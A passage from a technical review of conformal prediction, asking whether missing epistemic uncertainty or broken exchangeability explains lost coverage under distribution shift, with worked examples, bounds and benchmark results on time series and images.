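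CQR can also cover less than a constant-width interval. In the medical case that Rossellini and colleagues describe, the underrepresented group has the narrower range of outcomes. To imitate this, suppose the sparse region has half the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a smaller model error of 1.5. The absolute-error score gives every prediction an interval of plus or minus 1.71, which covers 66% of outcomes in the sparse region. A correct estimate of the noise there gives a band of plus or minus 0.82, to which CQR adds 0.22. The resulting interval, plus or minus 1.04, covers only 18%, because adapting correctly to the lower noise removed width that was compensating for model error.

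Varying the adjustment does not help if it varies with the noise. CQR-r, a variant that Sesia and Candès proposed in 2020, multiplies the adjustment by the width of the band, so a wide band gains more than a narrow one. In the example just given, CQR-r would reduce coverage in the sparse region further, to 13%. Sesia and Candès found that CQR-r did not produce shorter intervals on average than ordinary CQR. Rossellini and colleagues suggest that adapting the adjustment can still be useful, but that CQR-r adapts it to the wrong kind of uncertainty. The band already allows for noise, so the adjustment should be largest where the quantile estimates are poor.

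Calibration cannot supply the missing model uncertainty by itself, because it contributes only $\hat q$, which is the same for every patient. Any variation in interval width between patients comes from the fitted model, through the estimated quantiles in CQR or the spread of the dropout passes in a scaled dropout score.

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result using conformal p-values. The p-value of a candidate outcome is, roughly, the share of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's score, and the interval contains the candidates whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$. As a candidate moves away from the prediction, its p-value falls in steps. Under conditions that many standard regression scores meet, the steps are the same at every input, and only the distances between them can differ. Any measure of uncertainty that depends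 only on these steps therefore gives the same value for a 50-year-old in the middle of the trial population and an 85-year-old outside it. The result does not hold for classification, where the labels are discrete and the p-values can form a different pattern for each input.

### Does conformal prediction ignore epistemic uncertainty?

*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) says that most conformal methods, such as CQR, capture only aleatoric uncertainty and ignore epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) says that conformal predictors "primarily capture aleatoric uncertainty" and that standard methods assume a fixed and reasonably accurate model.

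Bianchi gives a fuller argument in *Conformal Prediction*, an essay about forecasting asset returns. All the calibration scores come from the same fitted model, and the proof of coverage treats that model as given. The method never averages over the other models that a different training sample might have produced. A Bayesian prediction does average over them, and its variance adds an epistemic term to a noise term, as the total variance of a dropout network does. Split conformal prediction has no counterpart to the epistemic term.

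Bianchi does not conclude that conformal prediction ignores estimation error. Errors on held-out data include both noise and the fitted model's realised error, so the threshold reflects both. This is why a conformal interval improves on one that estimates its noise level from the training errors.

Marginal coverage does not require averaging over the models that other trials might have produced, because the doctor's interval surrounds the prediction of one particular model. In the two-region example, raising the threshold from 1.64 to 1.88 gave exactly 90% marginal coverage on data like the calibration data, without any such averaging. Conformal prediction therefore does not ignore epistemic uncertainty as far as marginal coverage is concerned. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* makes the narrower claim that the scores typically do not take epistemic uncertainty into account, although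 the conformal sets do.

What split conformal prediction lacks is information about where the model error is large. Bianchi notes that a Bayesian interval widens at poorly supported inputs and that a constant threshold cannot. For a straight line fitted to $n$ patients' ages, with normal noise of known variance $\sigma^2$ and a flat prior, the epistemic variance at age $x$ is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right],$$

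where $\bar x$ is the average age. With 100 patients spread evenly between 40 and 70, this is about 1% of the noise variance at age 55 and 13% at age 85. The Bayesian interval is therefore about 6% wider at 85 than it would be if noise were the only uncertainty.

That 6% assumes that a straight line is the right model. If the drug's effect drops sharply after 75, every line that fits the trial data well will be wrong at 85 in the same direction. The lines may differ only slightly from one another and still all be far from the truth. So the strong claim is right that split conformal prediction doesn't account for model uncertainty, but averaging over other models accounts for it only if some of those models are close to right.

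Bianchi also shows that the missing term can be unimportant. In a linear model, its average size relative to the noise is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of data points. For a large panel of stock returns with few predictors, this ratio is less than 1%, and the Bayesian and conformal intervals almost coincide. Azizi and colleagues also note that the epistemic part of their intervals vanishes as the data grow, if enough of their models converge on the truth. They include it to keep coverage from falling too low in sparse regions when data are limited.

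### Methods that refit the model

Some relatives of split conformal prediction fit more than one model, so Bianchi's argument does not apply to the whole family. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) introduced the jackknife+, which fits $n$ models, each with a different data point left out. Let $\hat f_{-i}$ be the model fitted without point $i$, and $R_i$ its absolute error on that point. For a new patient $x$, the lower end of the interval is roughly the $\alpha$ quantile of the values $\hat f_{-i}(x)-R_i$, and the upper end is roughly the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the values $\hat f_{-i}(x)+R_i$. If the models' predictions for that patient differ, these values spread out and the interval can widen.

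The guarantee is weaker than for split conformal prediction. A 90% target ensures only 80% coverage in the worst case, although coverage in practice is usually close to the target. Leaving out one point also changes the training data only slightly. If the trial included a single 85-year-old among 100 patients, the prediction at 85 might depend heavily on her, but only one of the 100 models would lack her data, and one unusual value among 100 hardly moves the 90% quantile.

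Full conformal prediction also trains on the new input. In classification, for each possible label, it adds the new input with that label to the data, retrains the model and checks whether the resulting score is acceptable compared with those of the other data points. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh et al., 2026) shows how this retraining brings in epistemic uncertainty. It defines formability as the increase in a label's predicted probability when the model also trains on the new input with that label. Where data are scarce, retraining can easily raise the probability of any label, so false labels can enter the prediction set.

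For exact Bayesian training, formability has a simple formula. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the candidate label. Observing that label makes Bayes' rule reweight each model in proportion to $p_\theta$, which changes the average prediction from $\mathbb E[p_\theta]$ to $\mathbb E[p_\theta^2]/\mathbb E[p_\theta]$. The increase is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[p_\theta^2]}{\mathbb E[p_\theta]}-\mathbb E[p_\theta]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[p_\theta]}{\mathbb E[p_\theta]}.$$

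If two equally plausible models give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, observing that label once raises their average from 0.70 to about 0.76. If both give 0.7, the average stays at 0.70. Formability therefore depends directly on how much plausible models disagree at that input, and this disagreement is the epistemic term in the Bayesian variance.

Full and split conformal sets also differ in size because full conformal prediction trains on the calibration data, which may make its model more accurate. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and CoraML, a network of research papers linked by citations. The gap between the set sizes narrowed as the calibration set grew, and eventually reversed. This fits the theory, because adding a point changes a model less when the model has more training data.

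The exact formula holds only for Bayesian training, and deep networks need approximations to it. Full conformal prediction also requires retraining the model for every candidate label at every test point, which Schweizer and colleagues call computationally infeasible for modern neural networks. Most users therefore rely on split conformal prediction, which uses a single threshold.

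## Is the missing component the cause, or the broken assumption?

There are two competing explanations for why conformal intervals lose coverage under shift. One is that the base model has no epistemic term to widen the interval at unfamiliar inputs. The other is that the shift breaks exchangeability, so coverage is no longer guaranteed, whatever the base model.

### The case for each explanation

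The best argument that the missing component is the cause comes from comparing two methods on the same shifted data. Exchangeability is equally broken for both, so its failure cannot explain why one keeps more coverage. Azizi and colleagues note that conditional coverage can degrade substantially under shift, especially in extrapolation, where the epistemic uncertainty that CQR leaves out is typically largest. Schweizer and colleagues conclude from a simulated shift that calibration cannot repair an uncertainty signal that carries no information about the errors. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for classifiers, likewise predicts that conformal methods without good epistemic estimates will fail more severely when the inputs shift.

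The best argument that the broken assumption is the cause comes from keeping the model fixed and changing the data. A quantile model has no epistemic term before the shift either, yet its marginal coverage is on target. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, using 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a 90% target, conformal intervals around a linear regression covered 85.2% of outcomes when the records were in time order. The same method covered 89.9% after a random shuffle, which makes the records exchangeable. An epistemic component also doesn't guarantee coverage. Lawal and colleagues found that no method they tested, including a deep ensemble, kept nominal coverage under their hardest shift without abstaining.

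Both comparisons are sound, but neither shows what happens when the component is missing, the assumption is broken and the model makes no errors.

### A model that knows the true quantiles

Suppose a quantile model has no epistemic term, but its two curves are exactly the true 5% and 95% quantiles at every input. Each outcome then has a 90% chance of falling inside the band, whatever the patient's age or history, so the CQR score is at most zero with probability 90% for any mix of patients. With a large calibration set, the threshold is therefore practically zero, and CQR leaves the band almost unchanged. If the clinic moves to a district with mostly older patients, coverage stays at 90%.

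Exchangeability fails here, even for the scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for young patients and 2 for old ones, the chance of a score below 1 is 99.2% for the young and 96.8% for the old, so the distribution of scores changes with the mix of ages. But coverage depends only on the chance of a score below zero, which is 90% for both groups.

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, proved a version of this for estimated quantiles. They wanted intervals for how any patient would respond to a treatment, using outcomes only from patients who had received it. Treated patients often differ from the rest, so the method weights the calibration scores to correct for this covariate shift. Under mild conditions, coverage reaches the target in large samples if either the weights or the quantile estimates converge to the truth.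 If the quantiles converge, the share of inputs with coverage noticeably below the target also goes to zero, even if the weights are wrong. The result therefore extends to ordinary CQR, which uses equal weights even when there is a shift.

Under covariate shift, CQR loses coverage only through errors in the estimated quantiles, apart from chance variation in the calibration set. Coverage falls when new inputs land more often in regions where the estimates are wrong and the interval does not widen to compensate. If the estimates are exact, there is no error for an epistemic term to account for.

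Other scores can lose coverage even when the prediction is accurate. A constant-width interval around a perfect prediction of the mean still loses coverage if outcomes are noisier at the new inputs, because the threshold is too low. A score that divides by the dropout spread needs a noise term as well as the spread. If the network matched the true function and estimated its epistemic uncertainty perfectly, the spread would be zero and the score would be undefined.

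### Errors in the curves and errors in the threshold

Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, separate these sources of error. Let $D(x)$ be the sum of the absolute errors of the two estimated quantiles at input $x$, and let $\mu$ be an upper limit on the probability density of the outcome. For a finite threshold $\hat q$, the conditional coverage $c(x)$ satisfies

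$$|c(x)-(1-\alpha)|\;\le\;\mu\,D(x)+2\mu\,|\hat q|.$$

With true quantiles and a threshold of zero, the right-hand side is zero. The inequality does not depend on how often $x$ occurs, so it holds in both the old and new populations. It gives only an upper limit on the loss of coverage, and the actual loss can be much smaller. With standard normal noise, a threshold of zero and both curves 0.5 too low, the limit is 40 percentage points, but coverage falls only from 90% to about 86%.

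Covariate shift changes how much each input's error contributes to the average. Let $w(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ among new points divided by its frequency in the calibration population. If $w$ never exceeds $w_{\max}$, the average error of the curves can grow by at most that factor. In the earlier two-region example, where sparse inputs went from 5% to 60%, $w$ is 12 in the sparse region. The model's average error rises by the full factor of 12, from 0.15 to 1.8, because all of the error is in that region. If the largest error at any input is small, the average error stays small under any covariate shift, because an average can't exceed the largest value.

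More calibration data makes the threshold more accurate but leaves the curves as they are. To see how accurate the threshold can get, Isaev and colleagues hold the score fixed and assume that the analyst knows $w$ exactly. They construct a case in which all new patients are of one type, and only a share $1/(1+\chi^2)$ of the calibration patients belong to it. Here $\chi^2$, the chi-square divergence, measures the size of the shift and equals the average of $w^2$ over the calibration population, minus 1. With $m$ calibration points, every rule for choosing the threshold has a worst-case expected coverage error of at least a constant times

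$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{m}}.$$

Weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration score in proportion to $w$, achieves this rate. If a quarter of the calibration patients are of the right type, $\chi^2$ is 3 and 1,000 points have an effective sample size of about 250. For a 90% coverage target, the paper's large-sample formula gives an expected error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Getting the threshold right at $K$ separate inputs is harder, because each calibration point helps with only one of them. A second construction, for $K \geq 23$, raises the limit to order $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)K/m}$. With 64 inputs and the same shift, 1,000 calibration points leave about four for each input, which are too few to give a finite 90% interval on their own.

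These limits do not cover extrapolation, because they hold only when every kind of new input occurs in the calibration population. They also treat the score as fixed, so they describe how well calibration can do with that score, not how good the model is.

Isaev and colleagues tested a complete CQR pipeline on simulated data where the average outcome follows a sine curve and the new inputs tend to have higher values. When they estimated the quantiles with straight lines, which cannot follow a sine, unweighted CQR covered too few of the new outcomes. Weighting brought marginal coverage back to the target with the same straight lines, but it did not bring coverage to the target at each input. As the training set grew, that remaining error levelled off for the straight lines but kept falling for a small neural network, so it came from the model and not from the mismatch between the populations,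 which the weights had corrected.

### When the relation itself changes

Even true quantiles do not protect coverage against a conditional shift. If a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg on average, with normal noise of 3 mmHg, a model that estimates this distribution exactly gives a 90% band from 7.1 to 16.9 mmHg. If the manufacturer then alters the drug so that the average reduction is 6 mmHg with the same noise, the old band covers 36% of outcomes.

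An epistemic uncertainty estimate learned from the old data stays the same, because it depends only on the training data and the new patient's input, and neither has changed. If the members of a deep ensemble made similar predictions for a 50-year-old last year, they will still do so this year for a patient with the same inputs.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves this for any fixed function that predicts a model's error from the input. If the relation between input and outcome changes while the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same, no statistic computed from that function's values can detect the change better than chance. The paper also tests detection on a standard set of small images, using the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a shifted case above an unshifted one. Pooling the error estimates of 10,000 images gave an AUROC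 of 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but exactly 0.500 when only their labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) similarly found that a pure change in the relation left all its monitoring measures unchanged. Both results are expected, because identical inputs give identical estimates.

Detecting such a change requires observed outcomes. On stock data, Sanderink found that pooled error estimates separated good trading days from bad ones with an AUROC of about 0.55, while an index built from past outcomes reached 0.72.

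Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, point out that most real shifts combine covariate shift with a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and that the analyst can estimate only the covariate part from the inputs. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty may respond to that part. Many time-series models also use recent outcomes as inputs, so a change in the relation can soon produce unusual inputs, and the estimate can then respond after a delay. But its response depends on how unfamiliar the inputs look, which may have little to do with how much the relation has changed.

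A conditional shift can also raise coverage, for instance when the noise falls. Barber and colleagues stress that whether coverage will rise or fall cannot be known in advance without further assumptions. In their simulations, the input distribution stayed fixed while the coefficients of a linear relation changed. Coverage fell from 90% to 83.5% when the coefficients jumped twice, and to 83.8% when they drifted.

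### A bound on the loss

One bound applies to both kinds of shift. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $Z$ be the sequence of $n$ calibration points followed by the new point, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new point and the $i$-th calibration point swapped. Let $R(Z)$ be the list of their scores. Barber and colleagues prove that, for any data,

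$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}}\in C(X_{\text{new}})\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big).$$

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two points changes nothing in distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

The base model affects the bound through $R$. A weaker version of the bound uses the distance between the raw sequences $Z$ and $Z^i$, which is the same for every model. The distance between the scores is never larger and can be far smaller, for example when the drift affects only features that the model ignores. Barber and colleagues also analyze a case in which the analyst fits a linear regression to an outcome that is linear in the inputs, with normal noise of constant variance. The inputs may depend on one another over time, so the raw distance can stay well above zero. Under a condition on the inputs' covariance,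 the distance between the scores still shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

The two-region example shows the difference in numbers. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the bound simplifies when the points are independent, with one distribution for calibration and another for new data. The coverage loss is then at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The same argument works for the distributions of the scores. In the table, sparse inputs again go from 5% to 60% of the total, the noise is standard normal everywhere, and only the model error in the sparse region varies.

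| Model error in sparse region | Distance between data distributions | Distance between score distributions | Coverage lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 44 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 52 |

The same data shift breaks exchangeability in every row, so the model alone determines whether the coverage loss is zero or 52 points.

A poor model can still have a small distance between its score distributions. A model that predicts 3 too low for everyone has the same score distribution in both regions, so it loses no coverage under this shift, though its intervals are needlessly wide. The bound also does not separate model error from noise, since either can change the scores.

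The bound is hard to use as a forecast because the scores of new points are unknown until their outcomes arrive. The distance is also often larger than necessary. Coverage depends only on whether a score falls below the threshold, so comparing the cumulative distributions of the scores is enough. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives generally tighter bounds from the largest gap between these distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

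### Can the choice of score make the intervals robust?

In the blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) lists misreadings she found in medical papers, including the belief that the nonconformity score makes conformal prediction robust to distribution shift. Some papers describe the score as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect a shift. But if the score is the absolute prediction error, an 85-year-old whose blood pressure falls by exactly the predicted amount scores zero, even if the model's training data included no one over 70.

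Hullman also rejects robustness without extra knowledge. Even the methods with the weakest assumptions require the user to choose which kinds of shift to guard against. Adding an epistemic term to the score does not remove this requirement. *JUCAL* states that its method has no formal guarantee under extreme shifts, and claims only that good epistemic estimates should prevent extreme overconfidence far from the data.

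Her criticism is right about guarantees, but the choice of model and score can still affect how much coverage is lost. Barber and colleagues fitted models to 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in the other 1,957. With a 90% target, the intervals from linear regression covered 74.3% of the other counties, and those from quantile regression covered 78.2%. The shift broke the exchangeability that both methods need for their guarantee, but quantile regression lost about four points less coverage.

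## How much coverage is lost on time series and images?

Coverage loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, and replacing quantile regression with an ensemble usually recovers only part of it. Schweizer and colleagues make the most direct comparison, because they calibrated quantile regression, MC dropout and two kinds of ensemble the same way on the same time series.

### Scoring an interval

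Coverage alone is a poor way to rank methods, since an infinitely wide interval covers everything. The Winkler score combines width with the size of any miss. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$W=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max\{l-y,\;y-u,\;0\},$$

and lower is better. With a 90% target, $2/\alpha$ is 20. An interval from 6 to 18 mmHg scores 12 if it contains the outcome, and 32 if the outcome is 19.

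This score equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles, so the true quantiles give the best expected score. Quantile regression is therefore trained on the same measure used to evaluate it, which should help it on data similar to its training data.

Schweizer and colleagues modify the score to punish low coverage more heavily. Let $\hat C$ be the observed coverage on $N$ test points, and let $C_a$ be the target minus an allowance for sampling error, $1.645\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/N}$. They multiply the miss term by

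$$P=\exp\!\left(2\,\frac{\max(0,\,C_a-\hat C)}{1-\hat C}\right)$$

and average over the test points. With 216 points and a 90% target, $C_a$ is 86.6%. A method that covers 88% pays the ordinary price for its misses, while one that covers 80% pays nearly double. The allowance assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring points on a smooth curve.

### A sine wave with new components

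In the synthetic shift test, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences, learned to predict the next value of a clean sine wave that repeats once a day. The calibration data came from the same wave. The test data added two components, one with half the original amplitude and a period of about 33 days, and the other with 15% of the original amplitude and six cycles a day. Schweizer and colleagues kept the threshold fixed so that no shifted data could enter the calibration set.

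The network's forecasts still followed the series, but no score built on quantile regression reached valid coverage. The absolute error score also did poorly, because it gave intervals of constant width, set by the small errors on the clean wave. With MC dropout, the scores that use the spread of the passes gave wider intervals where that spread was larger, and coverage improved. Dropout with a score based on the quantiles of the passes had the best modified Winkler score, 0.23, and quantile regression did substantially worse.

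Exchangeability was equally broken for both models, so this result supports the view that the missing epistemic term matters. But the test puts quantile regression at an unusual disadvantage because the training data contained no noise. The true 5% and 95% quantiles therefore coincide, so a perfect band has zero width and any model error causes a miss. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, a band of plus or minus 1.64 would cover 74% of outcomes even with a model error of 1.

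Dropout's success may also have another explanation. Verdoja and Kyrki found that the spread of the dropout passes can grow with the size of the output, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. The new components changed the level of the series, so some of the widening may have had little to do with epistemic uncertainty.

The test is also small, with 216 points spanning 18 hours of one artificial series. In that time the slow component completes about 2% of a cycle, so it amounts to an offset or a slow drift. Schweizer and colleagues call the test extreme and not typical of normal use. It shows that quantile-based intervals can fail where dropout-based ones adapt, but not how often this happens.

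### The noise test

A second synthetic test used a sine wave whose noise was largest at the peaks and troughs. Quantile regression performed best, with intervals that widened where the noise was larger. After calibration, both of its adaptive scores gave a modified Winkler score of about 0.60, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for the absolute error. Dropout reached valid coverage after calibration too, but its interval widths followed the network's sensitivity to its inputs. The widths happened to be larger near the peaks, although they did not measure the noise there.

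Schweizer and colleagues describe the training data for this test in two conflicting ways. When describing the set-up, they say that the training, validation and test series share one clean wave and that the observed series includes the noise. When discussing the results, they say that the network was trained on clean targets and that noise appeared only in the test data. The first description fits the results better. A quantile network trained on clean targets could not have learned where the noise is large, and a threshold taken from clean calibration data would have been far too small to restore coverage. If the first description is right, there was no shift, and the test confirms only that quantile regression estimates noise well.

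### Six collections of real series

The real data came from a public repository and covered energy, finance, foot traffic and a mix of economic and demographic series. Each model predicted one step ahead from the three preceding values. Dropout used 100 passes, and each ensemble had 15 networks. Deep ensembles trained networks from different random starts, while bootstrap ensembles trained them on different resamples of the data. This time the threshold was recomputed from a sliding window of recent scores, so the results show how much coverage was still lost after this partial correction.

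The table shows the LSTM's average coverage as a percentage, against a target of 90%. The first column of results uses the absolute error, and its range covers all four base models. The other columns divide the error by the spread of the model's outputs.

| Collection | Absolute error | Quantile regression | MC dropout | Bootstrap ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts | 83–84 | 82 | 88 | 91 | 90 |
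| M4 Weekly | 90 | 84 | 82 | 91 | 90 |
| M4 Daily | 84–88 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 93 |
| FRED-MD (finance) | 83–87 | 85 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Solar power | 90 | 90 | 89 | 92 | 91 |
| Wind farms | 83–86 | 86 | 87 | 84 | 84 |

The pedestrian counts are the best evidence here that the missing component matters. Their test period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed foot traffic. With the absolute error as the score, all four models had almost the same coverage, so better forecasts did not give any of them a large advantage. Dividing the error by the spread raised coverage to 88% for dropout and to 90% or 91% for the ensembles, but did not improve it for quantile regression. These gaps of six to nine points are only about as large as the variation in coverage among the 22 series, which are not independent trials because they all went through the same pandemic.

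The gain also depended on the score. When the interval started from the 5% and 95% quantiles of the model's outputs, the ensembles covered only 85% or 86%. With a small transformer instead of the LSTM, dropout and both ensembles covered 80% with this score, no more than with the absolute error. In its basic form, this score adds the same constant to every band, so the band's width tracks the model's uncertainty less closely.

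On M4 Weekly, a set of 21 weekly series from a forecasting competition, the absolute error gave 90% coverage with all three network types. Dividing that error by the dropout spread reduced coverage to 82% for the LSTM, 84% for the transformer and 75% for the convolutional network. With the deep ensemble, coverage stayed between 88% and 91%.

The series must have changed over time to cause this drop, because on exchangeable data the rank argument holds for any score, even one that uses a poor estimate of spread. The dropout spread must also have changed in a way that did not match the errors. The absolute errors were stable enough for the sliding window to hold coverage at 90%, but the scaled errors were not. So an epistemic estimate can make a conformal interval less robust than one built without it.

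The wind farm results contradict the thesis in a different way, because quantile regression covered 86% and the ensembles 84%. On the other five collections, the deep ensemble covered between one and eight points more than quantile regression. On M4 Daily, however, both missed the 90% target by three points, with the deep ensemble at 93% and quantile regression at 87%.

The selection of series probably makes all these losses look smaller than they would be in practice. Schweizer and colleagues drew 30 series from each collection and discarded any on which at least two of their models had unacceptably high forecast error on the test set, leaving 18 to 27 per collection. This avoids extremely wide intervals from badly fitted models, but it also removes the cases where model error under shift was largest.

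### Eight image datasets

Losses were larger in an earlier benchmark, *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023). It has eight datasets in which a network predicts a number from a small image. Some of the shifts are artificial. In Cells-Tails, the training images contain between 50 and 150 cells and the test images between 1 and 200. In ChairAngle-Gap, the network estimates a chair's angle, but the training data leave out angles between 30 and 60 degrees. Others come from real changes of place or procedure, such as training on skin lesions photographed in Austria and testing on lesions from Australia.

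The study compared five methods: a single network with the absolute error, CQR, a Gaussian network that predicted a mean and a noise variance, and two ensembles of five networks each. One ensemble used plain networks and set the initial band from their disagreement alone, while the other used Gaussian networks and added a noise estimate. Each method's intervals were then widened or narrowed by one constant, set on validation data that resembled the training data. On two control datasets without a shift, all five methods covered between 90% and 91% of outcomes. Under shift, average coverage over repeated runs, in percent, was:

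| Dataset | Absolute error | CQR | Gaussian network | Plain ensemble | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 55 | 52 | 54 | 50 | 59 |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 66 | 70 | 69 | 75 | 73 |
| Wealth from satellite images | 87 | 82 | 84 | 87 | 87 |
| Heart volume | 60 | 71 | 73 | 71 | 80 |
| Brain tumour size | 89 | 88 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| Skin lesion size | 71 | 72 | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| Cell nuclei in tissue | 84 | 68 | 59 | 81 | 55 |
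| Buildings in aerial images | 64 | 76 | 70 | 77 | 81 |
| Mean of the eight | 72 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 75 |

On average, the three methods without an ensemble lost 18 points of coverage, and the two ensembles lost 15. The ensembles' advantage may be small partly because of the same dilution by an added constant, especially for the plain ensemble, whose band leaves out noise.

Some of the gain also came from better predictions. On heart volumes, the Gaussian ensemble's average validation error was 10.1, compared with 12.7 for a single Gaussian network. The ensemble's validation intervals were about a fifth shorter, yet it covered 80% of the shifted outcomes, compared with 73% for the single network. Averaging five networks reduced the model error and also provided an estimate of it, and the benchmark does not separate the two effects.

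The artificial datasets show roughly where coverage was lost. In ChairAngle-Gap, two thirds of the test angles lie within the training range. If coverage there was 90%, CQR covered about 29% of the angles inside the gap and the plain ensemble about 45%. In Cells-Tails, about half the test images have cell counts within the training range. Under the same assumption, coverage on the other half was about 14% for CQR, 10% for the plain ensemble and 27% for the Gaussian ensemble. Disagreement between networks therefore helped somewhat in the gap between two regions of training data but little beyond the training range, where networks of the same type may all err in the same direction.

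The usual ranking of methods reversed on the images of cell nuclei, which came from different hospitals with different staining procedures. The absolute error covered 84% and the Gaussian ensemble only 55%, even though the ensemble's intervals were longer on the validation data. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why methods with varying widths did poorly here. The plain ensemble also varies its width, but it has no learned noise estimate, and it covered 81%. This suggests that the noise estimates became too small on unfamiliar staining, and that adding the disagreement between the ensemble's models did not make up for it.

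A further analysis supports the view that coverage is lost mainly through model error. Gustafsson and colleagues measured shift by how much a network's average error increased from validation to test data. Coverage was generally worse where this increase was larger, with the cell nuclei as the clear exception. Coverage also fell step by step as they widened the range of test images in Cells-Tails.

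The benchmark also tested letting the Gaussian network decline images whose internal features looked unlike those of the training data. On Cells-Tails, this raised coverage from 54% to 89%, but the network made predictions for only 54% of the images. On heart volumes, it declined 29% of the images and coverage rose by only two percentage points. The benchmark did not include MC dropout.

### What later studies add

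Later regression studies have looked more closely at whether interval widths respond to a shift. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) used CQR with gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the tensile strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment. On a random split of 1,636 records, intervals with a 90% target covered 91.0% of outcomes. Coverage fell to 83.1% for unseen grades of steel, 76.1% for unseen families of grades and 37.6% for records from unseen sources. The average width rose only from 378 megapascals (MPa) on the random split to 412 MPa on unseen sources, while the typical error of a boosted-tree model rose from 114 to 277 MPa. Keeping the same ratio of width to error would have required intervals about 900 MPa wide.

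This is what one would expect from a quantile band with no epistemic term, especially one built from trees. But the study did not test CQR against a model with such a term. Different sources may also measure strength differently, and no estimate based on the inputs alone could reliably reveal that. In a simulation by Volkov and colleagues, holding out two of twelve groups reduced average coverage from 90.6% to 54.3%. The standard deviation between repetitions was 28.5 points, so the result depended heavily on which groups were held out.

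*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) measures how wide intervals must be to keep their coverage under shift. It calibrates on the shifted data, which restores the coverage guarantee, so a poor model leads to wider intervals. The experiments used the heart-volume images from the earlier benchmark and a random forest trained to estimate age from photographs of people aged 18 to 50. For people over 50, with 50 calibration points, CQR's intervals had to be 2.3 times as wide as for people in the training age range.

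Most of that extra width compensated for a single systematic error in the model, which predicted ages that were too low for the older group. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it could not predict an age above 50. When Ashouritaklimi and colleagues centred the score on the average calibration error, the intervals for the older group became about a fifth narrower than the same method's intervals for the younger group. The older group's outcomes were therefore not unusually noisy relative to the model.

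Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks through the pandemic, using gradient-boosted classifiers that returned sets of labels. The data covered the same periods for every task, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests detected a shift in every task but gave almost no indication of how much coverage each would lose. Losses tended to be larger where the classifier relied heavily on one feature. However, the predicted outcome differed between tasks, so the relation between inputs and outcomes may also have changed more in some than in others.

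*Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) found that raw quantile bands could not reliably reach their target coverage on time series, and linked this to distribution shift. But these bands are uncalibrated, so they can miss their target even without a shift.

Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, predicted how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins, using test molecules with unfamiliar core structures. Raw dropout intervals covered 16% of outcomes against a 90% target. Conformal intervals from the absolute error covered 91%, so an epistemic term had no lost coverage to recover. Those scaled by either of two uncertainty estimates from a network with several expert parts also covered 91%. The scale of the raw dropout spread was badly wrong, which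 calibration can correct. Unlike on M4 Weekly, though, the spread was useful for ranking predictions by error, and it did so almost as well as the best method in the comparison.

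## How can model uncertainty be built into a conformal interval?

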